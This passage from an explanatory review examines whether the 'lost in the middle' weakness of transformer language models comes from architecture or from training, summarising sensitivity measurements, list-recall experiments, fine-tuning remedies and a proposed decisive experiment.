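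They used these shares to predict how a token's influence depends on its position in ten models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They then measured each input token's actual influence by how sensitive the predicted next token's probability was to a small change in that input token. They defined a prediction's error as the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured curve.

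Over three collections of text, with 256 tokens per example, the new method had an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the model without a residual stream and 0.60 for the one that gave attention a fixed half of every layer. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the new method's errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. It was still the most accurate for every transformer tested, though the fixed half did almost as well for one BLOOM model.

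The result also held when the researchers measured influence by replacing each token's initial vector with zeros, rather than through very small changes. They recorded how the predicted token's score changed. The average error was 0.10 for the new method and more than 0.6 for the other two.

A more direct test of the residual stream's role multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. According to the theory, weaker attention should reduce the influence of the first 26 tokens and increase that of the last 26, and stronger attention should do the reverse. All 24 changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to rule out chance. Most were smaller than predicted. In one BLOOM model, weakening attention reduced the early tokens' share of influence by 0.74 percentage points, while the prediction was 1.21.

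This is good evidence that the balance between attention and the residual stream affects the curve in trained models. It doesn't show that the curve is there before training, because the researchers measured the attention shares after training. For models with RoPE, they also used what the trained attention layers moved between positions. Chowdhury makes the same objection to an earlier version of this work, that measurements from a trained network can't separate architecture from learning.

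### Before and after training

To avoid this problem, Chowdhury tested Qwen2-0.5B while its parameters were still random. The model has 24 layers and about half a billion parameters. Chowdhury measured how sensitive the final position's output was to each token in a text of 2,048 tokens.

In a wide network with random parameters, the dot products of queries and keys are close to zero, so attention is nearly even, as the formula assumes. The untrained model's ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the formula's. Sensitivity was high at the start, low through most of the text and high again at the final token.

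RoPE made almost no difference in the untrained model, where the curves with and without it had a rank correlation of 0.99. A random query or key is equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating it doesn't change the typical dot product. Two untrained GPT-2 models, which add position vectors to the tokens instead, also had U-shaped curves. This early pattern therefore doesn't require a position encoding that favors nearby tokens.

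Chowdhury then compared the untrained Qwen2-0.5B with the trained version on 200 texts. The ratio of the highest sensitivity to the lowest was about 100 before training and about 1,000 after. The trained model also had sharp peaks within the text. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, peaks appeared at the joins, so the model had learned to respond to changes of content.

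A shorter experiment followed a new model through its first 100 training steps. Peaks appeared within about 50 steps, while the middle stayed weak and fell further relative to the final token. But this run used only 50 documents, so it shows little about the effects of full training.

Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't overcome the disadvantage of the middle. The same measurements show that training also contributes to it, since the ratio between the highest and lowest sensitivity grew tenfold. Training also widened the rise in sensitivity at the end of the text, from one token to the last 10 to 15 per cent. Unlike the untrained model's one-token spike, this wider rise could help a model use its last document.

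The architectural case is weakest where it infers accuracy from sensitivity. An untrained model can't answer questions, so its curve shows only where a small change would affect the output most. A trained model may retrieve a fact perfectly from a position with low sensitivity if the signal is strong enough to identify the answer. Chowdhury acknowledges that the measure isn't retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and accuracy to future work.

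The comparison before and after training also covers only one small Qwen model and two GPT-2 models, and the Qwen texts were shorter than those in the usual 20-document test. Chowdhury calls the weak middle a structural inevitability in one place but says elsewhere that it may not be insurmountable. These statements are compatible only if the weak middle is inevitable before training but not afterwards.

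Attention sinks in the usual sense emerge only during training, although the paper also presents the high sensitivity at the start of the text as their true origin. At initialisation every token spreads its attention almost evenly, so the first token gets only about 0.4 per cent of the weight, averaged over all the queries in a text of 2,048 tokens. The usual threshold for a sink is 30 per cent. The first token can have a large influence through many layers without getting much weight in any of them.

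### Causal models without a U

A model with a causal mask and a residual stream can also produce other influence curves. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct an example with three tokens in which the second attends almost entirely to itself and the third almost entirely to the second. In a version of their model with many small layers, the middle token has an influence of about 0.84, compared with about 0.02 for the first and 0.14 for the third, even though the example satisfies the basic conditions of their theory.

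Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, treat the layers as steps in a continuous process and trace sensitivity backwards from the output to the input. In this analysis, the causal mask can strengthen the influence of early tokens and the residual stream can preserve an advantage for late ones, but neither effect is guaranteed.

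One counterexample is a model whose value matrices contain only zeros. The causal mask is still there, but attention moves no information, so the start gains no advantage. In another, the residual stream copies every token unchanged and the training objective depends equally on the outputs at all positions, so sensitivity is the same at every position. The residual stream favours the end only when the output that matters is read mainly from the end, as when a model predicts the next token after a prompt.

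The contributions of attention and the residual stream can also cancel. Suppose the residual stream carries signals of 1, ½ and 1 from the start, middle and end, while attention adds −1, ½ and −1. If we measure influence by the square of the signal, the influence of each is U-shaped, with values of 1, ¼ and 1. But the signals sum to 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle has any influence on the combined result. The mixture model can't represent this because it treats every contribution as a positive share.

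These examples refute the claim that the architecture always produces a weak middle, but they don't show that ordinary language models avoid one. Huan and Yuan tested their ideas only in small simulations with 48 positions and four numbers per position, where a U-shaped curve appeared under even attention.

### Learning to recall lists

People who study a list often remember its first and last items best. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) suggest that language models develop a similar pattern because training requires them to recall information from anywhere in the text for some predictions and mainly recent information for others.

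They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random parameters on lists of 64 nouns. In the first task, the model had to recall the whole list in any order. In the second, it had to recall only the last few items, with the number varying from one to seven. Every trial of the second task therefore required the final item, but only about one in seven required the seventh from the end. A third version required both kinds of recall after each list.

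| Training task | Accuracy by position | Where recall tends to start |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list | Nearly perfect throughout | At the beginning |
| Last items only | Higher for items nearer the end | Near the end |
| Both, GPT-2 models | U-shaped for the whole list | Near both ends |
| Both, Llama 3.2 1B | Nearly perfect throughout | At both ends |

Models trained only on the whole list had no weak middle in their accuracy. Their primacy effect was a tendency to start with the first item and continue in order. The researchers had shuffled the target answers, so the models didn't learn to start there from the training data. But this measure can exaggerate a slight preference, because a model that always chooses its top candidate will start with the same item every time, even if it gives all 64 items almost equal probability.

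Adding the second task produced the U in the GPT-2 models without any change in architecture, which is direct evidence that what a model has to retrieve in training can change the accuracy curve. The same training doesn't weaken the middle of every model, because Llama 3.2 1B remained almost perfectly accurate at every position. Llama still began its answers from both ends of the list, which suggests that the training affected its strategy.

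Salvatore, Wang and Zhang repeated the experiment with a task closer to ordinary text prediction. The model received a list of symbols followed by a short excerpt from it, and had to predict the symbols that came next. Accuracy was close to its maximum both when the excerpts came evenly from the whole list and when they came mainly from the end. When each trial included both kinds, the GPT-2 models again did worst in the middle, while Llama's accuracy dipped much less there.

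The results also support a role for architecture. The researchers trained T5, a transformer whose encoder lets every input token attend to every other, to recall whole lists. It had no primacy effect and was about equally likely to begin its recall at any position in the list. A recurrent network, which reads a list in order, had a strong primacy effect on the same task, so the training demands alone can't explain the difference.

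The comparison fits the idea that one-way processing favours early items, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the causal mask, because T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways, including having a separate encoder and decoder. The recurrent network isn't a stack of masked attention layers, so the number of routes through such layers can't explain why it favours early items.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang also tested whether attention sinks contribute to the U-shaped recall curve. They disrupted all the attention in layers with a strong sink at the first token. In the whole-list task, recall fell most for the first item, and the primacy effect disappeared. Performance hardly fell in the task of recalling only the last items. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shape disappeared and accuracy fell across the list.

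Sinks may therefore help a model use the start of a list, but disrupting whole layers could damage other mechanisms too. In a control experiment, disrupting attention at other positions affected recall only near those positions, so the first token seems to have a special role. These results don't show whether the model reads information from the sink or needs the sink to keep its attention heads stable.

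The larger gap is between these lists and ordinary pretraining. It is plausible that nearby words are especially useful for predicting the next one, and that some predictions depend on information from anywhere in a text. But the researchers chose the mixture of tasks without measuring how often ordinary text requires each kind of recall.

### Balancing the positions

If training causes the weak middle, a model should use all positions more evenly when the answer is equally likely to be anywhere. Wu and colleagues tested this with small attention networks that read eight items, each followed by its label, and then had to give the label of a final item. They used kinds of item that the networks had not seen in training, so the networks had to find the answer in the sequence.

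They measured the bias between two positions by putting identical items in both. The correct label was at one position in half of the tests and at the other in the rest, so any difference in accuracy between the two halves had to come from position.

The networks favoured early items even when trained with answers spread evenly over the positions. This preference grew with the number of layers under every position encoding tested. RoPE reduced it somewhat, and a direct penalty for distance reduced it more. The architecture therefore created a position bias, but on its own it didn't create a U shape with a weak middle and strong ends.

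A U-shaped performance curve did appear when the answer in training was always at the first or last position, with equal probability. Two-layer networks with RoPE or added position vectors did better at both ends than in the middle, even without a causal mask. A network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the start. None of the other uneven distributions of answer positions that the researchers tried produced a U.

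These experiments separate the two explanations better than measurements of finished language models can. In them, depth and the causal mask favour the start, while the training data determine whether the end gains a similar advantage. But the experiments used only eight items, so they are weak evidence about texts of thousands of tokens, where the disadvantage of the middle could be harder to overcome.

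### Fine-tuning a model to use every position

Fine-tuning shows whether a language model can overcome its position bias without a change in architecture. To flatten Mistral-7B's curve, Wang and colleagues gave the original model a prompt with the right document first and recorded its probabilities for each token of the answer. They then trained the model to produce the same probabilities when the document was elsewhere.

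The method gives more weight to positions where the two sets of probabilities differ most. Another part of the training objective preserves the model's answers when the document actually comes first. The table shows how these parts affected Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy, in per cent, on the 20-document test.

| Training | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
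| Copy the text of the good answers | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 |
| Match the probabilities | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| Full method | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

Training on the text of the answers flattened the curve mostly by making the model worse at the first position, so a small gap between positions isn't enough to show that a remedy works. The full method reduced the gap from 16.7 to 2.6 points and raised average accuracy, although accuracy at the first position still fell by 3.7 points.

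The effect was larger on the task of finding one of 140 pairs of random identifiers. Before training, Qwen1.5-7B was right every time when the pair came first but only 23.3 per cent of the time when the pair was three quarters of the way through the list. After training, it scored at least 93.2 per cent at all five positions tested. A model with a causal mask and a residual stream can therefore learn to retrieve information almost as well from the middle as from other positions.

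The benefit also carried over to longer inputs. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on prompts with 20 documents and tested it with 50. Training reduced the gap between its best and worst positions from 17.8 to 3.0 points. In Qwen2.5-32B, which had a smaller initial bias, the method reduced the gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points with 30 documents.

After the training, attention followed the right document more closely as the document's position in the prompt changed. This is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the researchers didn't measure whether the model's sensitivity to small changes also became more even across positions. The architectural disadvantage could still be there, with the trained attention heads compensating for it.

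The best recent models show little position bias on the 20-document test even without this special training, which also suggests that the architecture doesn't determine the accuracy curve.

### An experiment that could decide

The two sides disagree mainly about what ordinary training does to the initial imbalance. Chowdhury argues that training leaves the architectural pattern largely in place. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang argue that the weak middle is an adaptation to what models have to retrieve, although they accept that architecture contributes to primacy. Chowdhury's view rests mostly on measurements of sensitivity, while the opposing view rests on recall and accuracy. Both sets of measurements could be correct, since a model could have a U-shaped curve for sensitivity and a flat one for accuracy.

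A decisive experiment would train otherwise identical models from random parameters on the same long retrieval task. For some models, the answer would be equally likely at every position, and for others it would usually be near the beginning or end of the input. Half of the models in each group would use a causal mask, and half would let all input tokens attend to one another. The researchers would measure sensitivity and accuracy at every position throughout training, and would repeat the experiment with models of several depths.

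If the architecture is the main cause, causal models should remain less accurate in the middle even after long training on balanced data, while models with two-way attention should not. If the training data are the main cause, both kinds of model should have a weak middle when the answers in training are near the ends, and neither should when the answers' positions are balanced. Balanced training might also even out accuracy across positions but leave sensitivity U-shaped in the causal models. This would mean that the architecture makes the middle harder to use but does not prevent a model from learning to use it. The fine-tuning results make this outcome plausible.

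When Salvatore, Wang and Zhang trained models on whole lists, the models reached perfect accuracy everywhere, so this test would need a harder task. Huan and Yuan call for a similar test of the remedies they propose, with several random seeds and measurements of both influence and retrieval. To apply the result to commercial language models, researchers would also need to know how often predictions in ordinary pretraining text depend on information from the start, middle and end of the context.
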